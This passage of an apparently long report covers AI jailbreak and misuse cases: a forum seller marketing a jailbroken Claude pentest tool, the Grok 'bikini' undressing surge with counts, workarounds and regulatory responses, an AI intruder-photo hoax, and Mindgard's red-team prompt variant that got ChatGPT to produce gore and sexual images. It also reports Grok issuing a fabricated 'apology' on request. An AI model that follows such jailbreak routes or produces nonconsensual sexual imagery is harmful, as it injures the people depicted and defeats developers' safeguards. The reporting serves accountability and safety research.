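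Three graduate students tried to explain each message, first by reading only that message, then by also reading the 20 messages before and after it. Finally, they could read the channel's full history, search the web and use a language model. Other students then compared the explanations with reference answers that an information security expert had reviewed.

| What the reader had | Human readers | Larger language model |
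|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 2.7 | 37 |
| 20 messages before and after | 5.3 | 58 |
| Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | not tested |

The figures are the number of messages out of 100 that the reader understood correctly. Nearby messages hardly helped the students, who could often tell that a conversation was about crime but not what a particular word meant.

The last human score is probably too high, because the three students wrote the reference answers themselves after discussing their final explanations. The low scores are also not typical of Discord, since the researchers picked difficult messages and Japanese students were reading a lot of English slang. Still, the jump from 5.3 to 62.7 is too large for these problems to fully explain.

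The language model did better than the students when both were given the same nearby messages, perhaps because its training data contained more slang than the students had seen. But it sometimes gave a confident and completely wrong explanation when a code word also had an ordinary meaning. In one case it interpreted a reference to child sexual abuse material as a remark about food.

Outsiders may find a prompt template easier to understand than the group's conversation around it, because the author wrote the template for an AI system to follow. A moderator who receives a report with only one message attached may not be able to tell which model the members are discussing, whether the template worked, or what they used it for. To find out, the moderator would need the channel's history and some familiarity with the group.

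### Limits on what researchers can collect

Researchers depend on the platforms for data. Telegram limits how quickly a program can request it, and Ricaldi and colleagues also ran into outages and changing access rules. Cima's and Horta Ribeiro's studies of Reddit bans used Pushshift, a service that copied Reddit's posts in bulk. Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access in 2023, so data for a similar study of r/ChatGPTJailbreak would be harder to get.

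Ethical rules further limit which communities researchers can study. Ricaldi and colleagues collected data only from communities that were public or advertised on a public forum. Okatsu and colleagues studied Discord servers that required an invitation, but they got the invitations from public directories. The researchers stored the messages on an isolated server and do not publish them. They also used only language models they could run themselves, so no outside company would receive the data.

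These limits affect what researchers can learn about bans. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose to study The_Donald and Incels partly because both communities had moved to public websites. They note that studying a community scattered across private channels, for instance on Telegram, would have raised further technical and ethical problems. The best evidence about migration therefore comes from groups that were easy to follow, and the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak may have behaved quite differently if they did scatter across Discord.

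### From a free tutorial to a criminal product

Some people on criminal forums sell finished tools instead of sharing prompts. SC Magazine UK's *Jailbroken AI Tools sold on BreachForums* reports prices of up to $5,000 for jailbroken versions of popular models. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes Luciferus, a subscription service that can write malware without a jailbreak template.

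The security company Cato Networks followed one such seller from the first post. According to *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a new account named Trim appeared on a Russian-language cybercrime forum on March 13, 2026. Trim posted a detailed tutorial on jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus to make it write malware. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates the post to March 31.) Trim shared the tutorial for free, explaining that a newcomer had to earn the forum's trust by offering something useful.

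It seems to have worked. Another member replied in technical detail and confirmed the methods. Trim also told readers they could buy black-market access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram.

On June 21, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans websites for weaknesses. Penetration testing is legitimate when the site's owner agrees to it, but Trim was advertising to criminals. The program combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a second AI model and 14 ordinary scanning tools. Trim said it could examine a site and produce a report in under ten minutes.

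The platform was not yet clearly a paid service, although Maor calls it "commercially marketed". Trim gave free access keys to the first 50 testers, looked for partners to help make money from it, and linked to a public gallery of scans. Maor gives no price or number of customers. The claims about how well the jailbreak and the scanner worked come mostly from Trim, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

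Trim also said the instructions given to Claude came from a leaked system prompt, the hidden text a developer puts before a user's first message. The leaked text belonged to a different Anthropic model, Fable 5. Maor considers this a serious escalation because attackers who know the exact rules can look for ways around them. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic also relies on refusal training and separate classifiers, and a leaked system prompt doesn't reveal how those work.

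People who use AI Pentest Checker, like those who use the ready-made chatbots on FlowGPT, may never see the jailbreak, so removing the March tutorial from the forum would not stop the program. Anthropic could close the accounts the program uses, but Trim could buy access again. Changing Claude to block the jailbreak would be more effective, though Trim's tutorial already listed other companies' models to use when Claude refused.

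Cato published its report on July 21, 130 days after the date it gives for the tutorial. Neither Maor nor Infosecurity Magazine quotes a response from Anthropic or says whether Cato had warned the company earlier.

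## Grok and the "put her in a bikini" requests on X, 2025–2026

People who used Grok to make sexualized pictures of women on X in the winter of 2025–26 needed only one sentence, whereas Trim's readers needed a detailed tutorial and access to Claude. They replied to a woman's photo, tagged the chatbot's account and asked for less clothing, and the account publicly posted an altered picture. xAI made Grok and owned X, so a single company could delete the requests and pictures and change the model. About two weeks after the surge began, xAI blocked such edits by Grok's public account, but people could still make them in the separate Grok app and website.

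### How the requests spread

The request was a template with no exploit in it, and users applied it to a photo by replying to the post. Someone who copies a jailbreak from Reddit has to open another service and try the text there, and it may no longer work. On X, the request, the photo and the result all appeared in one thread, so anyone who read it could see that the wording worked and repeat it under another photo.

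Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under somebody else's post. Perhaps a quarter of the posts requested an image, so these figures also include people who only asked Grok a question. Still, they show that people were used to calling on Grok under other people's posts. Most of the people asking for images didn't show a face or a recognizable first name on their profiles. Among those who did, about 83% appeared to be men.

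Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the images Grok posted that week, which 8,500 accounts had requested. Each account requested a little over two of them on average, so the sample doesn't suggest that a small group made most of the images. On the jailbreak forums of 2023, a small group of persistent posters had to keep refining their prompts, while Grok users could get an image with a plain request. The software recognized a public figure in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

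X also collected Grok's pictures in the media tab of the chatbot's profile. According to Gizmodo, images of undressed women and altered political photos came to dominate the tab, and X eventually disabled it.

### From the edit button to the block

Users had made similar requests in May 2025. That summer, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, 2026). 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes the surge as part of a much longer history of abuse on X, where the Taylor Swift images had also spread two years earlier.

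| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Users ask Grok to undress women in photos |
| December 27–30 | Such requests grow to hundreds |
| December 29 | X offers users a feature for editing photos with Grok |
| December 31 | Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| January 3, 2026 | X warns that it will act against users who request illegal images |
| January 8 or 9 | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
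| January 14 | X announces a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing |
| March 19 | The Grok app and website limit image generation to paying subscribers |

The Quint found an increase in bikini requests on December 27, including several from one user who went from post to post, and hundreds by December 30. Musk's picture therefore seems to have made an existing practice much bigger, although PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits him with starting the trend. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31, a 14-fold increase. The new editing feature had appeared only two days before the picture, so the totals can't show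 how much each contributed to the increase.

The trend soon spread beyond photos posted on X. PetaPixel reports that users were uploading photos from elsewhere to request bikini pictures, so even people without an account could become victims.

X's first restriction left several ways to make the images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that Grok's account began telling users they needed a subscription, while the standalone app still made pictures for free. An "Edit image" button on X also remained available to everyone. Even so, the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. The fee and the extra step probably stopped people who were only joining in with a joke, but subscribers could still make the images.

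The second restriction covered subscribers too. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's announcement that it had taken "technological measures" to prevent the Grok account from making such edits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X blocked newly generated images of people in revealing clothing, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

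### Why the counts differ

Four groups tried to measure how much of Grok's output on X was sexualized. They used different samples and definitions, which makes their results seem to disagree more than they do.

| Who counted | Dates covered | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
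| Genevieve Oh, independent researcher | 24 hours, about January 5–6 | Images posted by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues, The New York Times | December 31 – January 8 | 525,000, from January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |

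All but Oh are known to have used AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to assess whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and how much they were wearing, then checked 100 images by hand. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

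The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center found 12,995 such images in a random sample of 20,000 and applied that share to about 4.6 million images, which gives 3,002,712. That total isn't accurate to the last few digits, but a random sample of that size gives a reliable percentage if the software classified the images correctly.

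The 1.8 million and 3 million figures differ mostly in whose images they include. According to Newswav, the center's total included almost two million images of women, which is close to the newspaper's figure. The center also covered two more days, and The New York Times chose a cautious method.

Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour is consistent with these totals. It covers a single day and was reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Over their whole periods, the newspaper's estimate averages about 8,300 images an hour and the center's about 11,400. Some later accounts misreport Oh's finding. Indicator gives 6,700 as the total for all 24 hours, which would be 24 times too low, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* moves the day to late December.

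None of these four counts measures consent. An image could be counted just for showing someone in swimwear, and some people asked Grok to edit their own photos. Indicator noticed that adult performers, and accounts for AI-generated performers, were doing this to benefit from the attention. The detection company Copyleaks tried to count only nonconsensual images and cautiously estimated about one a minute in the stream of images it watched on December 31. That is far below the other rates, but it came from the first day of the surge and may have covered only part of Grok's output. The number of people whom Grok undressed against their will is unknown, though certainly large, and it would be a misreading to describe the total as "three million nonconsensual images."

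Estimates for children are less certain because they rest on few images. The center identified 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Even if the software judged every age correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing among 20,000. That is less than a third of the center's rate, but the check covered an earlier week and a narrower category.

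Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This presents an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every picture the center called sexualized met a legal definition. Some surely did, but it's impossible to tell from the center's sample how many.

All four counts also leave out whatever people made privately in the app and on the website. Researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly, but they could lose even that access. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

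### What still worked after January 14

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine of the agency's reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person in the photo was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit.

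| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. A system that considered consent at all should have easily refused these requests. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. Other failures were error messages, missing replies or pictures of someone else, so some may not have been refusals.

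The lower rate in the second round doesn't show that xAI had improved its safeguards. With so few requests, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the company didn't answer when Reuters asked what it had changed. The first round also began on the day X announced the block.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests from Reuters. WIRED had obtained bikini deepfakes from Gemini and ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, so those two weren't reliable either. Still, Reuters' comparison shows that a company could make a chatbot refuse such requests.

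X had changed Grok's public account, whose replies everyone could see, much more than the private chatbot. Reuters found that the account no longer produced images in such large numbers. Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in some other close-fitting clothing.

WIRED reviewed about 1,200 links to pictures and videos from the Grok app and website and found them far more graphic than the images on X, according to Pixel Envy. WIRED could see only content that someone had shared or that Google had indexed, so the collection isn't typical of private use. It does show that Grok could produce more explicit material than the bikini images that most coverage was about at the time.

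In June 2026, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarizes another WIRED investigation. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Grok would make sexual images from a prompt with no explicit request for them.

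### How the wording changed

At first, people changed their wording because Grok kept granting their requests, and each public success gave other users an idea for something more extreme. They did not have to disguise what they wanted. The Quint traces how users went from asking for smaller clothing to asking for see-through clothing, while others asked for sexual poses or signs of violence.

The January 14 block gave people a reason to disguise their requests. X had narrowed what Grok would draw without making it check whether the person in the photo had agreed. This stopped the best-known version of the request but left room for variants.

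Members of a Telegram group that 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg had been following traded such workarounds and were already using Grok when the public trend began. Indicator quotes one member who complained that too many people using Grok under girls' posts would "destroy grok fakes" and said people should do it in private groups.

The member was right about the public account, which X restricted within days of the worst publicity. The January restrictions on X barely affected members who used the app instead. They could still make sexual images of real people in private after the people who treated the requests as a public joke had lost access.

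The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes a similar exchange on a dark web forum, where users discussed Grok's abilities and shared images that included topless girls. The foundation reported the users' claim that they had made the images with Grok.

Maiberg concluded that nonconsensual images are "the cost of doing business with AI image generators", though some companies prevent them better than others. Pixel Envy objects that product design matters a great deal. Reuters' test supports this for casual requests, since three competing chatbots refused prompts that Grok usually fulfilled. Maiberg's view better fits the Telegram group, whose members moved to other tools whenever one company improved its safeguards.

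### X's and Musk's account

From the start, X held that the person who types the request is responsible. Its safety team announced on January 3 that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Musk repeated this. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) points out that X neither apologized nor announced any change to Grok in the statement.

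X's position has some merit. The users chose the victims, and in Britain they can face prosecution for making such images. Their requests were public and attached to accounts, so X could identify them more easily than Microsoft could identify anonymous users on 4chan. Besides suspending accounts, the company sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first such case. By November the company had brought at least three.

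But lawsuits against individual users can't deal with millions of images. xAI could change the model, and the number of images on X fell as soon as the company restricted the feature. If press reports are accurate, the weak safeguards were at least partly a choice. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle, who cites internal documents obtained by The Washington Post. According to CNN reporting cited by Indicator, the surge followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration about limits on Grok's image and video generation.

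On January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok, "literally zero". He may not have seen any. Grok typically refused to make nude images on X, and the pictures of children that researchers found there mostly involved swimwear, underwear or transparent clothing, which his statement didn't cover. A week earlier, however, the Internet Watch Foundation had reported topless images of children that dark web users said they had made with Grok. If those users were telling the truth, a broader claim that no such images existed would be false.

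Readers mistook some of Grok's statements for xAI's. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account that said "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) explains that Grok had generated a widely shared apology because a user asked for one. xAI had posted nothing. A chatbot can produce an admission or a promise on request, so neither is evidence of what its developer knows or intends.

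By November 2026 xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. The company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It also says that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". That explanation fits jailbreaking but not the first week of January, when plain requests were enough.

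### What governments did

India acted first. On January 2, the Indian IT ministry gave X 72 hours to deal with the images, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*. X's first restriction came about three days after that deadline.

Three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok, Indonesia on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. All three had restored access by February 1, Malaysia and the Philippines after the company had added safeguards or promised changes. The blocks put pressure on xAI quickly, but they also cut off all legitimate use of Grok in those countries. The January 14 restrictions can't be attributed to the blocks alone, because other governments and the press were demanding the same thing. When Reuters ran its second round of tests, days after Malaysia and the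 Philippines had lifted their blocks, the private chatbot had changed little, at least for users in the United States and Britain.

Investigations in Europe and lawsuits in the United States have moved much more slowly.

| Authority | First formal step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Open, with no provisional finding as of October 14 |
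| European Commission | Announced an investigation of X on January 26 | Undecided on December 3 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued X, SpaceX and related companies on November 23 | Newly filed |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it announced an audit in which staff would use test accounts on X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The regulator had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, a separate problem from the one that prompted the investigation, and the company fixed this.

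Ofcom's case doesn't include xAI. The UK's Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture posted on a social network like any other user post, but it doesn't cover some chatbots. The law firm Katten explains that a chatbot is exempt if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom therefore focused on whether X had dealt with the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigations of X and xAI in February.

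The European Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed them all. If the Commission agrees, its decision could close the gap that Ofcom faces, because platforms could no longer leave chatbots built into their services out of their risk assessments.

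Courts and privacy regulators have reached some decisions sooner. The Amsterdam court ordered its ban in March, and Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

The two American states are suing under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January by claiming to have stopped the edits when its app and website still made them. It also alleges that charging for the feature "simply made that generation profitable". The state is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) notes that both lawsuits rely heavily on journalists' investigations. No court has tested the allegations yet.

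One of Virginia's allegations is that users openly traded jailbreak prompts for sexualized images and that Musk's companies failed to deal with them promptly. If a court accepts this argument, a public post with a working template could count as notice to the developer, which would then have to act within a reasonable time. Developers would have a strong reason to monitor forums, though what they found could expose them to liability.

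### Image, tool or written instructions

Several laws now cover parts of this problem, but many depend on how much of the body a picture shows. Most definitions of an intimate image require it to show parts of the body that a bikini covers.

| Law | The image | The tool | The written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes, if it counts as intimate | No | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if illegal and shared on a covered service | Some chatbots | Only if the text is itself illegal |
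| UK offence of creating intimate images | Yes, against the person who makes it | No | No |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Other laws already ban child abuse images | Models optimized to make child abuse images | Guides to making child abuse images with AI |
| EU AI Act ban | No | Yes | No |
| Virginia's consumer protection law | No | Claims the company makes about its safeguards | Only as evidence |

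In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, a co-sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, called many of the Grok posts "a clear violation of my legislation". Indicator doubts that a bikini picture would qualify for removal under the Act. Reuters' reporters say the law could cover content such as full nudity or explicit sex acts, which they did not ask Grok for. Cruz may have been thinking of the more explicit images, and his opinion doesn't bind a court. Even for images that clearly qualify, the Act's removal duty took effect only in May, four months after the surge.

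The British government announced on January 12 that an offence of creating intimate images without consent would take effect that week, and that it planned to ban undressing tools. The offence applies to the person who makes the image. A lawyer Reuters consulted thought xAI might also face criminal liability, but only if someone could prove that it had deliberately set up Grok to make such images.

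The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, in force since December 2, applies whether or not anyone shares the result. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards providers can use to comply. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so the most common Grok request of January 2026 would probably fall outside it, unless the clothing was transparent or the person was a child.

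The ban had little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites still accessible in the EU a day after it took effect. One day is too short to judge a law that regulators have to enforce against companies that may be abroad. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta, whose services help people find such apps, how they keep them from spreading. In January, Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores, although they had removed smaller undressing apps over the previous two years.

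Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it hadn't enforced the Digital Services Act. The slow investigation supports this criticism. But that act deals with platforms, and the ban also applies to undressing websites that aren't part of a social network.

Only the British offence covering guides to making child sexual abuse images clearly applies to written instructions. Extending it to guides for undressing adults might help against the guides that circulated in June, but it would have done almost nothing about the January surge, because the template was a short sentence that millions of people had already seen and that anyone could have thought of without a guide.

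## Joke prompts that turned harmful, 2025–2026

People who sent Grok bikini requests openly asked for what they wanted, so xAI could have refused the requests based on their wording alone. Two other templates looked innocent. In autumn 2025, people used AI to make pictures of a homeless stranger inside their home and sent them to relatives, some of whom called the police. In May 2026, a security firm told OpenAI that a small change to a popular joke prompt led ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualized images.

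### How the homeless-man hoax spread

Pranksters took a photo at home, had an AI tool add an unkempt man, and texted the result to a friend or relative. Young's *Police warn against pranking people with AI images of homeless intruder* describes pictures of the man knocking at the door, eating in the kitchen or lying in bed. The pranksters often claimed the man had said he was an acquaintance, then used the recipient's worried reaction in a social media video.

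The template asked an AI tool to add a homeless man to a photo the user supplied, and people learned it largely from TikTok videos. Gizmodo's *Police Say People Keep Calling 911 Over an ‘AI Homeless Man’* reports that most of the tutorials there recommended Snapchat's AI tools. PetaPixel's *‘AI Homeless Man’ Photo Trend on TikTok is Wasting Police Time* (2025) names Google's Nano Banana, an image model that edits photos from plain-language instructions. Police1's *‘AI homeless man prank'* lists both, along with a ready-made template in the video editor CapCut. If one developer had refused the request, people could have used another tool.

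Nobody has a good count of the videos. Young reports hundreds under the hoax's hashtags, and Gizmodo found more than 1,200 under one of them. Police1 reports 19.7 million posts for a search for instructions, but that presumably includes many unrelated videos.

Users soon swapped in different strangers. Some women sent their boyfriends pictures of a shirtless plumber or maintenance man, and other people added men in balaclavas.

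### Emergency calls and charges

Irish news sites were reporting police call-outs by October 3, 2025, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025). Ireland's police said emergency deployments had happened "on a number of occasions", as quoted in Global News' *Social media prank using AI home invader ‘bluntly stupid,’ police warn*. Police in Round Rock, Texas, received two 911 calls after teenagers texted their parents AI-generated pictures of an intruder. Najib (2025) reports three incidents in Salem, Massachusetts, and "a few" in Yonkers, New York, in *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*.

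The BBC's *Police issue warning over AI homeless man prank* describes a call to Dorset Police in England from an "extremely concerned parent" whose daughter was home alone. Gizmodo also lists a call in Poole, but this was almost certainly the same call, since Poole is in Dorset and the police there described the caller in the same words.

Police knew of only a few calls in each place, but they had to treat each one as a real break-in. A Round Rock commander told NBC that officers might clear a house "with guns out". Captain John Burke of the Salem police worried that armed officers could confront a resident or neighbor who knew nothing about the joke. Burke compared the hoax to swatting, or making a false report to send armed police to someone's home. The comparison is only partly right, because most of these pranksters seem to have wanted a reaction they could film, not a police response.

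In a typical case, the person who called the police believed there was an intruder, which could matter in court. Massachusetts law covers anyone who causes emergency services to be sent to a nonexistent emergency, with up to two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine. The Round Rock police pointed to a Texas law against knowingly filing a false report, which fits less well if a teenager only texted a parent. In Brown County, Ohio, the sheriff's office announced charges against two juveniles after two incidents within 24 hours, according to WCPO's *'Very concerning TikTok trend'*. The office didn't specify the charges, though Ohio made swatting a felony in 2023.

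The best-documented case happened in North Bethesda, Maryland, on October 8. A woman texted her husband a picture of a man on their couch and said the man had forced his way in. The Banner, citing a court document, reports that the husband called the police and sped home through intersections while about eight police cars headed for the apartment. Officers found the woman unharmed, sitting near a phone on a tripod. The authorities charged her with two counts of falsely alleging a crime to 911, although her husband had made the call.

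In August 2026, a North Bethesda woman agreed to pay the county police $1,000 to have the charges over her AI prank dismissed (Planas, 2026, *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police for AI prank*). FOX 5 DC's *Maryland woman to donate $1,000 to police after faking home invasion* calls the payment a donation. Because the case was settled, no court had to decide whether lying to a spouse by text can count as a false report to 911.

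A woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, made a more conventional false report. On October 7 she told police that a man had broken in and attacked her, and she showed them a picture made with ChatGPT. Marcus reports in *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story* that a detective immediately recognized the picture as part of the online trend. The woman denied following trends but admitted that she had lied. She pleaded no contest and received probation and a fine.

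### What the companies could have blocked

No company seems to have announced a change to its image tool because of the hoax. TikTok didn't comment on the hoax directly, but has said that creators must label AI-generated content and that it aggressively removes videos that break its guidelines. Snapchat didn't answer Gizmodo's questions.

TikTok's labeling rule could do little for the victims because it applies to the videos, which pranksters posted after the hoaxes were over. The victims had already received the pictures in private messages.

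A mark on the picture itself is more likely to reach the victim. Before the hoax, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had announced that it would put a small ghost logo with a sparkle on AI images when users export or save them. Someone who thinks there is a stranger in the house with their daughter may not notice the logo or know what it means, and the sender can crop it out. According to PhoneArena, Snap had also introduced a review to remove problematic prompts while it develops its AI Lenses. That review covers Snap's own features and wouldn't necessarily stop a user from asking an approved tool for an image of a man on a couch.

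A developer could have stopped this prank and its plumber variant by refusing to add strangers to photos of homes, but that would also have blocked people making a film storyboard, an advertisement or a picture for a homelessness charity. A rule against adding only homeless people would have been easier to justify and just as easy to evade, since users could have requested a man in a balaclava, who is at least as frightening. A classifier can't make a better distinction from the request or the picture, because both can be the same when the recipient is in on the joke and no harm is done.

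Banning accounts has a similar problem. The developer sees someone edit a photo of a living room but doesn't see the text message that presents the picture as real. It could ban the account if the police identified the sender, but by then officers would already have gone to the house. CapCut's template was easier to stop because the company could presumably remove it from its own app, though people could still have made the pictures elsewhere.

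Much of the public response came from the police, who tried to prepare potential recipients. Dorset Police asked people to check whether a message was a prank before calling 999, and forces in Ireland and Yonkers posted example pictures. This advice works whichever tool made the picture, but a parent who stops to check may lose time when the intruder is real.

A year later, in August 2026, another hoax caused panic in Britain and Ireland with pictures and videos of someone dressed as the Cat in the Hat. British police believed that AI was responsible (Toole, 2026, *Police Blame A.I. For 'Evil' Cat In The Hat That Sparked Panic*). By mid-September, American authorities had arrested or charged several teenagers over the trend, and schools had increased security (Tech Times UK, 2026, *AI Turned the Cat in the Hat Into a Horror Threat*). Some of the posts included threats, which police can act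 on whether or not the picture breaks an AI company's rules. A filter built for the homeless-man hoax would not have caught the Cat in the Hat images.

### The altered joke prompt for ChatGPT

The images in the ChatGPT case did break OpenAI's rules. Mindgard, a British company, sells red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find weaknesses so that its developer can fix them. Its researcher Jim Nightingale slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing widely because it produced funny images. Given the altered prompt, GPT-5.4 produced gory images, sexualized images, and some that were both.

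The main account is a BBC report of June 18, 2026, which Capital FM republished as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The BBC saw how the researchers prompted the model and viewed some of the results, including images of a dead young woman covered in blood and another tied up and gagged. It didn't publish the wording of the prompts.

| 2026 | Event |
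|---|---|
| May | Mindgard reports the problem to OpenAI and receives an automated reply |
| May or June | OpenAI apparently tries to block the prompt, but Mindgard easily gets around the block |
| June | The BBC contacts OpenAI, which then adds safeguards |
| By June 18 | Mindgard still gets disturbing images after further small changes |
| July | Mindgard finds that the prompt also works on Grok |

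The original joke wasn't a jailbreak, because people used it to get images that OpenAI allows. Mindgard's variant was a jailbreak in effect, because it produced images that OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT prohibit. The guidelines prohibit erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, and extreme gore, with exceptions for contexts such as news and art. The variant had no slot for a harmful request, however, and according to the researchers, it didn't specify what the images should show.

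Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that ChatGPT produced the gore and sexual content of "its own volition". A simpler explanation is that the model had to fill in whatever the prompt left open. Nightingale believes the images reflect the model's training data. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without access to that data. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation expert who wasn't involved in the research, told the BBC that models do not understand intent or context.

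Mindgard benefits commercially from finding alarming flaws in famous products, but its central finding still seems sound, since the BBC saw the evidence and OpenAI responded with new safeguards instead of disputing it. Garraghan's further predictions are weaker because Mindgard had not produced the images they describe. He told the BBC that more work would probably uncover other kinds of harmful image, and told Axios that he suspected some would bring the police to a user's door.

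It's also unclear how often the variant worked. Neither the BBC nor Axios gives a success rate or describes an ordinary user who found it. The homeless-man hoax sent police to people's homes, whereas the known harm from Mindgard's variant is limited to what its researchers saw. Nightingale said the images left him "shaken, and in tears". Someone editing the joke for fun could conceivably have come across similar pictures by accident.

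The images showed AI-generated adults, but Mindgard had previously shown that ChatGPT could be tricked into making nude deepfakes by swapping in a real person's face. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made by another method.

### OpenAI's response

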